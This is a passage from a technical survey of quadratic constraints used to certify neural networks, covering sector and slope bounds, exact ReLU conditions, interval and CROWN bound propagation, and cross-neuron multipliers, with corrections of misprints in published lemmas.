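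The reason for using a class of functions has changed too. In Lur'e's problem, the engineer did not know $\varphi$ and needed a proof for the whole sector. Someone verifying a network knows that every neuron computes $\tanh$, or ReLU, and uses the sector only because it makes the problem an LMI. The proof can then fail because of a function in the sector that no neuron computes, much as the circle criterion proved stability only up to $k = 8.12$ for a loop that is stable at every gain.

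## Quadratic constraints on a single activation function

How conservative a certificate is depends first on which inequalities the analyst chooses for the activation functions. For one neuron, the graph of $\varphi$ is a curve in the $(v, w)$ plane, and each quadratic inequality holds on a region that contains the curve.

Fazlyab and colleagues write such an inequality with a symmetric matrix $Q$. The function $\varphi$ satisfies the quadratic constraint (QC) defined by $Q$ if

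$$\begin{bmatrix} v \\ \varphi(v) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} v \\ \varphi(v) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } v .$$

For one neuron, $Q$ has three rows, and for a layer of $n$ neurons it has $2n + 1$. As with IQCs, any nonnegative weighted sum of valid QCs is also valid, and the solver chooses the weights.

### What the constant 1 adds

Robust control traditionally leaves out the 1 and uses only the pair $(v, \varphi(v))$. A quadratic form in that pair has the same value at $(v, w)$ and at $(-v, -w)$. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* that every such constraint that ReLU satisfies therefore also holds for the flipped ReLU, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v) = \min(0, v)$. Adding more of these constraints cannot separate the two functions.

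The inequality $w \ge 0$ does separate them, but it is affine, not quadratic. With the 1 in the vector it becomes a QC like any other:

$$\begin{bmatrix} v \\ w \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} v \\ w \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = 2w \ge 0 .$$

Bounds on a neuron's output fit too: $\tanh$ satisfies $1 - w^2 \ge 0$.

### Sectors and slopes

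Suppose the graph of $\varphi$ lies between the lines $w = \alpha v$ and $w = \beta v$, with $\alpha \le \beta$. For positive $v$ this means that $w - \alpha v$ and $\beta v - w$ are both nonnegative. For negative $v$ the lines swap places and both differences are nonpositive. Their product is nonnegative either way, which gives the sector inequality:

$$(w - \alpha v)(\beta v - w) = -\alpha\beta\, v^2 + (\alpha + \beta)\, v w - w^2 \ge 0 .$$

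At $v = 0$ the sector constraint reduces to $-w^2 \ge 0$, so only a function with $\varphi(0) = 0$ can satisfy it. Both $\tanh$ and ReLU satisfy it with the sector $[0, 1]$. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) uses this constraint to describe the $\tanh$ neurons of a controller.

The slope inequality comes from applying the same argument to chords. Take two pre-activations $v$ and $v'$, and write $\Delta v = v - v'$ and $\Delta w = \varphi(v) - \varphi(v')$. If every chord of the graph has slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

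$$(\Delta w - \alpha \Delta v)(\beta \Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } v, v' .$$

For a differentiable function this amounts to bounding the derivative.

When $\varphi(0) = 0$, setting $v' = 0$ in the slope inequality gives the sector inequality with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The converse fails because a sector bound restricts only the chords that start at the origin. The piecewise-linear function $\psi$, the counterexample to Aizerman's reasoning in the previous section, lies in the sector $[-1, 1]$, but it falls from $0.8$ to $-0.3$ as its argument rises from $-0.8$ to $-0.4$, a slope of $-2.75$.

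### Offset sectors and incremental constraints

If a controller has biases, its neurons usually have nonzero pre-activations at equilibrium. Sector constraints through the origin still hold, but they cannot be used to prove stability. A Lyapunov proof needs the change in $V$ plus the weighted constraint to be at most zero everywhere, including at the equilibrium, where the change in $V$ is zero. For a $\tanh$ neuron with equilibrium pre-activation $v_* = 1$, the sector expression $w(v - w)$ equals $0.762 \times 0.238 \approx 0.18$ at that point, so the condition fails for any positive multiplier.

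Yin and colleagues therefore centre the sector on the equilibrium point $(v_*, w_*)$, where $w_* = \varphi(v_*)$:

$$\big(w - w_* - \alpha (v - v_*)\big)\big(\beta (v - v_*) - (w - w_*)\big) \ge 0 .$$

The left side now vanishes at the equilibrium. A slope restriction $[\alpha, \beta]$ implies this offset sector at every $v_*$, but tighter bounds may hold at a particular point. For example, the steepest chord of $\tanh$ from $(1, 0.762)$ touches the curve again near $v = -0.46$ and has slope about $0.816$. So $\tanh$ satisfies the offset sector $[0, 0.82]$ around $(1, 0.762)$ for all $v$, although its slope reaches 1 at the origin.

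An incremental QC compares two arbitrary evaluations instead of fixing one of them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } v, v' .$$

The slope inequality is the standard example. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, use a definition that also covers offset sectors. It lets $v$ range over one set and $v'$ over another, and gives an offset sector when the second set contains only $v_*$. The vector needs no constant 1 because subtracting one evaluation from the other cancels the biases.

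The choice between an offset sector and an incremental constraint depends on what is being proved. An offset sector suits a proof that a loop settles at a known equilibrium, because it uses the known input and output there. Incremental constraints suit comparisons of two unknown inputs, such as bounding how far a classifier's scores can move when its input moves by a given distance, and comparisons of two trajectories. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) analyzes whether two runs of a loop from different starting states converge to each other, and how strongly a difference in disturbances can affect the difference in outputs. It applies the incremental constraint to the whole network. If $\sqrt{L}$ bounds the network's Lipschitz constant (its largest output change per unit of input change), then an input difference $\delta\xi$ and an output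 difference $\delta w$ satisfy $\|\delta \xi\|^2 - \|\delta w\|^2 / L \ge 0$. Bounding the output itself over a set of inputs requires constraints on values, where the constant 1 matters again.

### An exact description of ReLU

Three conditions determine $w = \max(0, v)$ completely:

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w(w - v) = 0 .$$

The equation leaves only $w = 0$ or $w = v$, and the inequalities require $w$ to be the larger of the two. The graph of ReLU lies on the boundary of the sector $[0, 1]$, and the two inequalities exclude the half of each boundary line that is not on the graph. Vahedi Noori and colleagues call these conditions positivity, positive complement and complementarity. Fazlyab and colleagues give the corresponding conditions for $w = \max(\alpha v, \beta v)$, which covers leaky ReLU: $w \ge \alpha v$, $w \ge \beta v$ and $(w - \alpha v)(w - \beta v) = 0$.

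The multiplier of an inequality must be nonnegative, since a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality. The multiplier of an equation $e = 0$ can have either sign, because the equation is equivalent to the two inequalities $e \ge 0$ and $-e \ge 0$. With nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, these contribute $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)e$, and $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$ can be any real number.

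Some true statements about ReLU need the negative sign. Write $v$ as the difference between $w$ and $w - v$, which for ReLU are its positive and negative parts, and consider the claim

$$w^2 + (w - v)^2 \ge v^2 .$$

The left side minus the right is $2w(w - v)$, which is zero for ReLU. Getting this difference from the sector expression $w(v - w)$ requires multiplying by $-2$. The sector bound alone cannot prove the claim, because $\tanh$ also satisfies the bound and the claim is false for $\tanh$. At $v = 1$, $\tanh$ gives about $0.64$ on the left side and $1$ on the right.

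This exactness does not carry over to differences between two evaluations. For any $\Delta v > 0$ and any $\Delta w$ between 0 and $\Delta v$, ReLU produces exactly these differences at $v = \Delta w$ and $v' = \Delta w - \Delta v$, since $v'$ is not positive and its output is zero. The differences fill the whole sector, so no constraint on the increments of a single ReLU can be tighter than the slope restriction $[0, 1]$. The multiplier for this restriction must be nonnegative. Incremental analysis of a ReLU network can improve on the restriction only with constraints that couple several neurons, or with knowledge of where the pre-activations lie.

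### Enclosing tanh in several sectors

No finite list of quadratic inequalities describes $\tanh$ exactly, because its graph is not made up of pieces of lines or other conics. The graph touches the boundary of the sector $[0, 1]$ only at the origin and moves away from both boundary lines as $v$ grows. At $v = 3$, the sector allows every output from 0 to 3, but the true value is $0.995$.

Fazlyab and colleagues suggest bounding the function by sectors at several points and taking their intersection, illustrating this with three sectors for $\tanh$. The next table shows the effect for sectors centred at the origin and at $v = \pm 1$. The sectors at $v = \pm 1$ are the offset sectors worked out above, with $\beta = 0.8163$.

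| $v$ | $\tanh(v)$ | Sector $[0,1]$ at the origin | Adding $1 - w^2 \ge 0$ | Adding the sectors at $\pm 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.353 to 0.463 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.762 to 1 |

Each extra sector adds one multiplier per neuron but does not change the size of the matrix inequality. The enclosure is exact at the sectors' centres, so it makes sense to centre new sectors where the network's pre-activations tend to lie.

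### Sigmoid, ELU and GELU

Not every activation function fits the sector $[0, 1]$ with slopes in $[0, 1]$. The sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-v})$ equals $\tfrac12$ at zero, so it lies in no sector through the origin. Its derivative is $w(1 - w)$, which never exceeds $\tfrac14$, a bound that *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) also derives. The right constraint is an offset sector around $(0, \tfrac12)$:

$$\left(w - \tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac14 v - w + \tfrac12\right) \ge 0 .$$

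Multiplied out, this has linear and constant terms, which the 1 in the vector makes room for.

Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope interval as $[0, 1]$, as do Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. This interval is valid but looser than the tight one, $[0, 1/4]$. In a chain of three sigmoid neurons with unit weights, the product of the upper slope bounds is 1 with the loose interval and $1/64$ with the tight one.

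The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals $v$ for $v \ge 0$ and $a(e^v - 1)$ for $v < 0$, with $a > 0$. Fazlyab and colleagues give $[0, 1]$ as both its sector and its slope interval for every $a$, which is wrong when $a > 1$. The slope is close to $a$ just left of zero, so both intervals must then extend to $a$.

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which GPT-2 uses in every block, is harder to handle. It is defined as $\varphi(v) = v\,\Phi(v)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes that $\Phi$ takes values strictly between 0 and 1. Since $\varphi(v)/v = \Phi(v)$ for $v \neq 0$, GELU lies in the sector $[0, 1]$.

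Its slopes do not stay in $[0, 1]$. With $\phi$ for the normal density, the derivative and second derivative are

$$\varphi'(v) = \Phi(v) + v\,\phi(v), \qquad \varphi''(v) = (2 - v^2)\,\phi(v) .$$

The slope $\varphi'(v)$ of GELU has its extremes at $v = \pm\sqrt2$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) computes the maximum as about $1.1289$ and shows that $\varphi'(-v) = 1 - \varphi'(v)$, so the minimum is about $-0.1289$. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) finds the same two extremes. GELU decreases until $v \approx -0.75$, where its value is about $-0.17$, and then increases.

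Fazlyab and colleagues stated in 2019 that all commonly used activation functions are gradients of convex functions. In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function never decreases. GELU decreases for some inputs, so it is not such a gradient. A method that relies on a false constraint is unsound. For example, software that assumed GELU's slope lies in $[0, 1]$ would certify that a chain of twelve GELU neurons with unit weights never amplifies a change in its input. But if the biases set each neuron's input to $v = \sqrt2$, where the slope is about $1.1289$, the chain amplifies small changes by a factor of $1.1289^{12} \approx 4.3$.

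The repair is simple. The two extreme slopes add up to exactly 1 and their product is about $-0.1455$, so the correct slope inequality is

$$\Delta w(\Delta v - \Delta w) + 0.1455\,(\Delta v)^2 \ge 0 .$$

This is the familiar inequality for $[0, 1]$ with some slack, and any method that allows a negative lower slope can use it. Shah and Cortés allow any real $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Xu and Sivaranjani assumed a lower slope of zero in their earlier algorithm, ECLipsE, and had to rework its layer-by-layer calculation to allow general intervals. They repeat the claim that all common activation functions are slope-restricted, which is fair if $\alpha$ can be negative.

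GELU's sector $[0, 1]$ can still be used without slack to analyze an equilibrium at zero. The affine bound $w \ge -0.17$, rounded down slightly to keep it valid, helps for negative $v$. At $v = -3$, the sector alone allows outputs down to $-3$, while the true output is about $-0.004$.

### Activation functions that mix neurons

MaxMin takes two pre-activations and returns the larger and then the smaller. GroupSort generalises it by sorting larger groups. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants like these functions because they do not shrink gradients, but neither function is slope-restricted neuron by neuron. For example, if $v_1$ stays at 1 while $v_2$ rises from 0 to 2, the first output of MaxMin rises from 1 to 2 even though its own pre-activation, $v_1$, has not changed.

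An obvious way around this is to write MaxMin with ReLUs:

$$\max(v_1, v_2) = v_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 - v_2), \qquad \min(v_1, v_2) = v_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v_2 - v_1) .$$

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that with slope constraints on the two ReLUs, the best provable Lipschitz constant for MaxMin is $\sqrt2$, while the true value is 1. To see why, suppose $v_1$ rises by 1 while $v_2$ stays fixed. The slope constraints allow the first ReLU to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 1, in which case both outputs rise by 1, a change of length $\sqrt2$. This is impossible for the real MaxMin because sorting preserves sums, and the outputs' sum has risen by 2 while the inputs' sum has risen by only 1.

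Pauli and colleagues build their constraints from that missing fact and from the fact that sorting never increases distances. For one group, with $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of ones, the part of their constraint that they use in computation is

$$\lambda\left(\|\Delta v\|^2 - \|\Delta w\|^2\right) + \gamma\left((\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v)^2 - (\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta w)^2\right) \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

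The multiplier $\gamma$ may have either sign, as with ReLU, because it belongs to an equation.

They tested the result on MaxMin networks that classify handwritten digits. For a two-layer network with 16 units per layer, their bound on the Lipschitz constant was 22.6, compared with 23.9 from the ReLU rewriting and 23.5 from multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. A search over all sorting patterns gave an upper bound of 22.0, only slightly tighter than theirs. For an eight-layer network with 32 units per layer, their bound was 401, while the ReLU rewriting gave 1,078.5, worse than the 780 from the product of norms. Sampled gradients gave a lower bound of 113 for the eight-layer network, so the new bound may be up to about 3.5 times the true constant.

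The Householder activation also generalises MaxMin. Given a unit vector $h$, it leaves $v$ unchanged if $h^\top v \ge 0$ and otherwise reflects it to $(I - 2hh^\top)v$. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found an exact test for whether this function satisfies the QC defined by a matrix $M$, without the constant 1. The test checks that two matrices are positive semidefinite:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I \\ I \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} I \\ I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} I \\ I - 2hh^\top \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} I \\ I - 2hh^\top \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

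The function is linear on each of two half-spaces. A quadratic form has the same value at $v$ and $-v$, so if it is nonnegative on a half-space, it is nonnegative everywhere. This symmetry is helpful here, although it also meant that quadratic forms could not be used to distinguish ReLU from its flipped copy.

### Softmax and attention

Softmax turns a vector of scores into probabilities, $w_i = e^{v_i} / \sum_j e^{v_j}$. It is the gradient of a convex function, and Fazlyab and colleagues give it the slope interval $[0, 1]$, in a vector version of the slope inequality. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, halves the interval by proving that

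$$\Delta w^\top \left(\tfrac12 \Delta v - \Delta w\right) \ge 0 .$$

The constant $\tfrac12$ cannot be smaller. Softmax comes arbitrarily close to it when two entries share nearly all the probability equally.

An attention head in a transformer multiplies a query vector by key vectors to compute scores, applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, and uses the probabilities to average value vectors. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that heads are hard to certify because of the product of query and key, not because of softmax. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query and keys each vary within a box. It takes polynomial time when the query is fixed and the tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids.

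A semidefinite relaxation can include a product of two unknowns directly, because the product is quadratic. The exponential in softmax is not, so Ataei adds a separate convex constraint, an exponential cone, that represents $a \ge e^t$ exactly, and bounds the exponential from above with a straight line. The certificate's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. On every head of GPT-2 small, the certificate was tighter than those from CROWN and $\alpha$-CROWN, two methods based on linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei certified each head separately, for perturbations of its normalised input tokens.

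## Local constraints from bounds on each neuron's input

The sector $[0,1]$ allows a $\tanh$ neuron to output zero at every pre-activation. In the loop $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - \tanh(x(k))$, the state would then grow by 20% per step, so a proof based on this sector alone must fail, even for trajectories that start close to the origin. Yin and colleagues call the global sector "often too coarse for stability analysis". While $|x| \le 3$, however, the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ is at least $0.33$, and the proof with $V(x) = x^2$ only requires it to exceed $0.2$.

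A sector bound that holds only on an interval is called a local sector. A certificate may use it if the pre-activation stays in the interval for every input under consideration, so the analyst needs a proven interval for each neuron before writing down its constraint. (In a feedback loop, the analyst must also prove that the states stay in the set from which the intervals came.)

### Interval propagation

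Suppose that the vector entering a layer lies in a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$, so that its entry $j$ is between $c_j - r_j$ and $c_j + r_j$. If $y^\top$ is a row of $W$ and $\beta_0$ the matching bias, the pre-activation is $y^\top c + \beta_0 + y^\top \delta$ with $|\delta_j| \le r_j$. The last term is largest when every $\delta_j$ has size $r_j$ and the sign of $y_j$, which gives $\sum_j |y_j| r_j$. For the whole layer,

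$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. A nondecreasing activation function then maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\varphi(l), \varphi(u)]$, and these intervals form the box for the next layer.

For GELU, which is not monotone, the new interval must also reach down to the function's minimum if that lies between $l$ and $u$.

Here is a ReLU example with inputs $x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1]$ and two hidden layers:

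$$v_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 1, \qquad v_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 1,$$

$$v_3 = w_1 - w_2 + 2.4, \qquad v_4 = w_1 + w_2 - 5 .$$

The input box has centre $(0,0)$ and radius $(1,1)$. The first layer's pre-activations have centre $(1,1)$ and radius $(2,2)$, so both lie in $[-1, 3]$. ReLU maps this interval to $[0,3]$, with centre and radius $1.5$. In the second layer the centres are $2.4$ and $-2$, and both radii are 3:

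$$v_3 \in [-0.6,\ 5.4], \qquad v_4 \in [-5,\ 1] .$$

The radius has grown from 1 to 3, although the true ranges, $[0.4, 4.4]$ and $[-5, -1]$, both have radius 2. The bounds are loose because a box does not capture the dependence between neurons. Reaching $v_3 = 5.4$ would require $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0$ together, but $w_1$ equals 3 only at $x = (1,1)$, where $w_2 = 1$.

The error compounds with depth. Take a chain of layers that all have the weight matrix

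$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Multiplying by this matrix twice gives back the original vector, so after ten layers the true radius is what it was at the start. Interval propagation multiplies the radius by $\sqrt2$ at each layer, and after ten layers it is 32 times too large.

### Local sectors for tanh

The ratio $\tanh(v)/v$ falls as $v$ moves away from zero in either direction, so its minimum on $[-\bar v, \bar v]$ is at the ends, and the local sector is $[\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v,\ 1]$. The lower slope is $0.92$ for $\bar v = 0.5$, $0.76$ for $\bar v = 1$ and $0.33$ for $\bar v = 3$. The global sector has a lower slope of zero because the ratio tends to zero as $\bar v$ grows.

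For an asymmetric interval with $l < 0 < u$, the lower slope is the smaller of $\tanh(l)/l$ and $\tanh(u)/u$. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the lower slope is the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ at the endpoint farther from zero, and the upper slope is the ratio at the nearer endpoint. The formula in Fazlyab and colleagues' paper swaps these two slopes on negative intervals. The swap doesn't affect the sector inequality, which is symmetric in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but it could cause errors in software that expects $\alpha \le \beta$.

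Replacing the global sector with a local one never invalidates a proof. For a local sector $[a, 1]$ with $0 \le a < 1$,

$$w(v - w) = \frac{(w - av)(v - w) + a\,(v - w)^2}{1 - a} .$$

The global expression is therefore a positive multiple of the local one plus a square. In any proof that uses the global sector with multiplier $\lambda$, one can substitute the local sector with multiplier $\lambda/(1-a)$ and drop the square.

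Proofs about an equilibrium with nonzero pre-activation $v_*$ need the offset version. Yin and colleagues take the flatter of the two chords from $v_*$ to the ends of the interval:

$$\alpha = \min\left( \frac{\tanh(u) - \tanh(v_*)}{u - v_*},\ \frac{\tanh(v_*) - \tanh(l)}{v_* - l} \right), \qquad \beta = 1,$$

and they add that $\beta$ can be smaller. For $v_* = 1$ and the interval $[0, 2]$, the two chords have slopes $0.20$ and $0.76$. The chord slope falls steadily from one end of this interval to the other, so the tightest offset sector is $[0.20, 0.76]$. Without the interval it was $[0, 0.82]$.

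Incremental constraints need bounds on the slope of $\varphi$ over the interval. For $\tanh$, whose derivative is $1 - \tanh^2(v)$, the smallest slope is at the end farther from zero. The largest is at the nearer end, or equals 1 if the interval contains zero. Xu and Sivaranjani state the general rule correctly, but their printed formula for $\tanh$ omits the case of an interval containing zero. On $[-1, 1]$ it gives $0.42$ for both the smallest and the largest slope, but the largest is 1. Their formula for ELU has a similar error. With $a = 1$, it gives 1 as the smallest slope on $[-1, 1]$, when the true value is $0.37$. Either error would make a certificate unsound.

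Xu and Sivaranjani also find the intervals differently, for an input set that is a ball of radius $\delta$. For each neuron they compute a Lipschitz bound $L$ from the input to its pre-activation, using the earlier layers' constraints to tighten the bound. The pre-activation then stays within $L\delta$ of its value at the ball's centre. As the ball shrinks, the lower and upper slope bounds of a smooth activation function converge to the same number, and in their experiments the final Lipschitz bound approaches the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre.

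### Sorting ReLU neurons

Intervals can reduce relaxation error even though three conditions already describe ReLU exactly. One of those conditions, $w(w - v) = 0$, is not convex, and a semidefinite program that combines many such equations can be inexact. If the interval shows that a neuron never switches, a linear equation replaces all three conditions, and that neuron contributes no relaxation error.

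| State of the neuron | Interval | Exact relation | Inequality whose multiplier becomes free in sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | $l \ge 0$ | $w = v$ | $w - v \ge 0$ |
| Always inactive | $u \le 0$ | $w = 0$ | $w \ge 0$ |
| Undecided | $l < 0 < u$ | $w = \max(0, v)$ | none |

The multiplier of $w(w-v) = 0$ is free in all three cases. The extra freedom is useful because proofs often use the reverse inequality. For instance, proving that an active neuron outputs at most 3 when $v \le 3$ requires $w \le v$, which is $w - v \ge 0$ with a negative multiplier. Fazlyab and colleagues also free the multiplier that links two neurons if both are always active or both are always inactive.

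In the example above, interval propagation leaves all four neurons undecided. For such neurons, the local constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues does not use the endpoints $l$ and $u$. An analyst can include them by adding $(v - l)(u - v) \ge 0$ or the linear upper bound on ReLU, $u(v - l) - (u - l)w \ge 0$.

Eliminating a decided neuron is often better than giving it a free multiplier. Xu and Sivaranjani show that when a neuron's two slope bounds coincide, its multiplier can grow without limit without changing the optimum, so a solver may return huge values that cause problems in later steps. They solve for the other multipliers first and then give these neurons multipliers of similar size. If every neuron in a layer is decided, they merge the layer into the next one. Decided neurons also simplify mixed-integer methods. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural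 Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), they need no binary variables.

### A misprint in the local ReLU constraint

In Lemma 4, Fazlyab and colleagues collect these local constraints in one matrix $Q$, whose block $Q_{22}$ multiplies products of post-activations. Their global version, Lemma 3, has $Q_{22} = -2(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda) + T)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of neuron $i$'s equation and $T$ contains the multipliers that link pairs of neurons. The local version omits $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$, so its $Q_{22}$ is $-2T$.

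To check it, let $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ be the local slopes of neuron $i$: both 1 if it is always active, both 0 if always inactive, and 0 and 1 if undecided. In every case $(w_i - \alpha_i v_i)(w_i - \beta_i v_i) = 0$. Multiplying by $-2\lambda_i$ gives

$$-2\lambda_i w_i^2 + 2\lambda_i(\alpha_i + \beta_i)\, v_i w_i - 2\lambda_i \alpha_i \beta_i\, v_i^2 = 0 .$$

The coefficient of $w_i^2$ is $-2\lambda_i$, whatever the neuron's state. The block should therefore be $-2(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda) + T)$, as in the global version. The proof in the paper's appendix starts from a sum that includes this term, so its absence from the lemma is a misprint. (The appendix also reverses the sign of the inequality for pairs.)

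The missing term makes the printed lemma false. Without it, the remaining terms add up to $2\lambda_i w_i^2$ instead of zero. This is still nonnegative when $\lambda_i \ge 0$, but $\lambda_i$ can have either sign in the lemma. With $\lambda_i = -\tfrac12$, the printed constraint becomes $-w_i^2 \ge 0$, which holds only if the neuron outputs zero, so a program that copied the printed block could certify an unsafe network.

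### Replacing intervals with linear bounds

Interval propagation discards the dependence between neurons at every layer. CROWN retains much of this dependence by working backwards from the pre-activation to be bounded, replacing each earlier post-activation with a linear upper or lower bound until only the inputs remain. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) contrasts this with forward propagation, where each layer is relaxed without accounting for the layers after it and the errors accumulate. The backward pass often gives much tighter bounds with moderately more computation.

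For the upper bound on $v_3$, CROWN uses $w_1 \le \tfrac34(v_1 + 1)$, the line through the ends of the ReLU graph on $[-1,3]$. For $w_2$, which has a negative sign in $v_3$, it needs a lower bound and chooses $w_2 \ge v_2$, because the interval extends farther above zero than below. Substituting the inputs gives

$$v_3 \le \tfrac34(x_1 + x_2 + 2) - (x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 2.4 = -\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac74 x_2 + 2.9 \le 4.9 .$$

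Most of the dependence on $x_1$ has cancelled. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound for $w_2$, and $\alpha$-CROWN optimises the slope. With slope $\tfrac34$, $x_1$ cancels completely and the bound drops to $4.65$.

| Method | $v_3$ | $v_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $[-0.6,\ 5.4]$, undecided | $[-5,\ 1]$, undecided |
| CROWN | $[-0.1,\ 4.9]$, undecided | $[-5,\ -0.5]$, inactive |
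| $\alpha$-CROWN | $[0.15,\ 4.65]$, active | $[-5,\ -0.5]$, inactive |
| True range | $[0.4,\ 4.4]$, active | $[-5,\ -1]$, inactive |

With the $\alpha$-CROWN bounds, the whole second layer becomes linear. Where CROWN leaves a neuron undecided, it still shrinks the triangle formed by ReLU's two lower bounds and its upper line. The triangle's area is $\tfrac12 |l| u$, which for $v_3$ drops from $1.62$ to $0.245$. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also describes both benefits, fewer undecided neurons and smaller relaxations. Its method uses interval propagation only to supply the initial bounds that the backward pass needs.

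*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes that this family of methods relaxes neurons with linear inequalities and so cannot get past the convex relaxation barrier, which $\alpha$-CROWN reaches. In the example, $4.65$ is also the exact maximum of $v_3$ when each first-layer ReLU may take any value in its triangle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how newer versions of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN go further by splitting cases, adding cutting planes or pruning the input set.

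### What better bounds gain

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) provides the clearest measurement of how much tighter intervals improve a semidefinite certificate. It tested an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLU neurons, using a relaxation that includes each neuron's interval as a quadratic constraint. The same solver certified 83.0% of the test images with interval arithmetic and 91.2% with CROWN bounds. No sound method could certify more than 93.4%, the share still correctly classified under a gradient-based attack, so the better intervals closed about four fifths of the gap to that limit. This result is for one network, and the benefit for others will depend on how loose their original intervals were.

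Semidefinite programming can also improve linear bounds. Over a ball of radius $\rho$, the largest value of $g^\top x$ is $\rho\|g\|_2$. Standard bound propagation replaces the ball with the box that encloses it, where the largest value is $\rho\|g\|_1$, which can be $\sqrt n$ times larger in $n$ dimensions. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) derives its linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation on the ball, and proves that for ReLU on a ball centred at zero this relaxation is exact and can tighten the bounds by up to a factor of $\sqrt n$.

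Some recent work on neural network controllers still relies on plain intervals. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) propagates them from an assumed range around the equilibrium in the first layer. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* starts from the smallest box that contains an assumed set of states, which adds some looseness before the first layer. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) instead uses layer-by-layer linear relaxations to derive a sector for the whole network. Intervals have a simple closed formula, which is convenient during training because every change in the weights also changes the local sectors. If the weights are final, the analyst can compute the tighter bounds once, before solving the semidefinite program.

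## Multipliers that link neurons sharing one activation function

Sectors and intervals constrain each neuron separately, so a proof that uses only these constraints does not use the fact that all the neurons in a network usually share one activation function. A shared activation function is a repeated nonlinearity, and it satisfies further constraints that link the neurons.

### The joint inequality for two neurons

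A slope restriction $[\alpha, \beta]$ bounds every chord of the graph of $\varphi$. If neurons $i$ and $j$ both apply $\varphi$, the points $(v_i, w_i)$ and $(v_j, w_j)$ lie on one graph, and the line between them is a chord. Hence

$$\big(w_i - w_j - \alpha(v_i - v_j)\big)\big(\beta(v_i - v_j) - (w_i - w_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

This is the slope inequality again, but $\varphi$ is now evaluated in two different neurons during a single pass through the network.

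Take $f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x)$. At $x = 5$, the sector $[0,1]$ and the bound $1 - w^2 \ge 0$ allow each neuron any output from 0 to 1, so the difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ could be anything from $-1$ to 1. The pre-activations always differ by exactly 1, so the joint inequality with slopes in $[0,1]$ reads $d(1-d) \ge 0$. It gives $0 \le d \le 1$ for every $x$, and the true maximum is $2\tanh(\tfrac12) \approx 0.924$. The proof of the upper bound is the kind of weighted sum that a solver looks for:

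$$1 - d = d(1-d) + (1-d)^2 .$$

Fazlyab and colleagues give each pair a multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ and add up the inequalities. With $e_i$ for the $i$-th unit vector, $v_i - v_j = (e_i - e_j)^\top v$, and the weighted sum is

$$(w - \alpha v)^\top T\,(\beta v - w) \ge 0, \qquad T = \sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij}\,(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top .$$

For three neurons,

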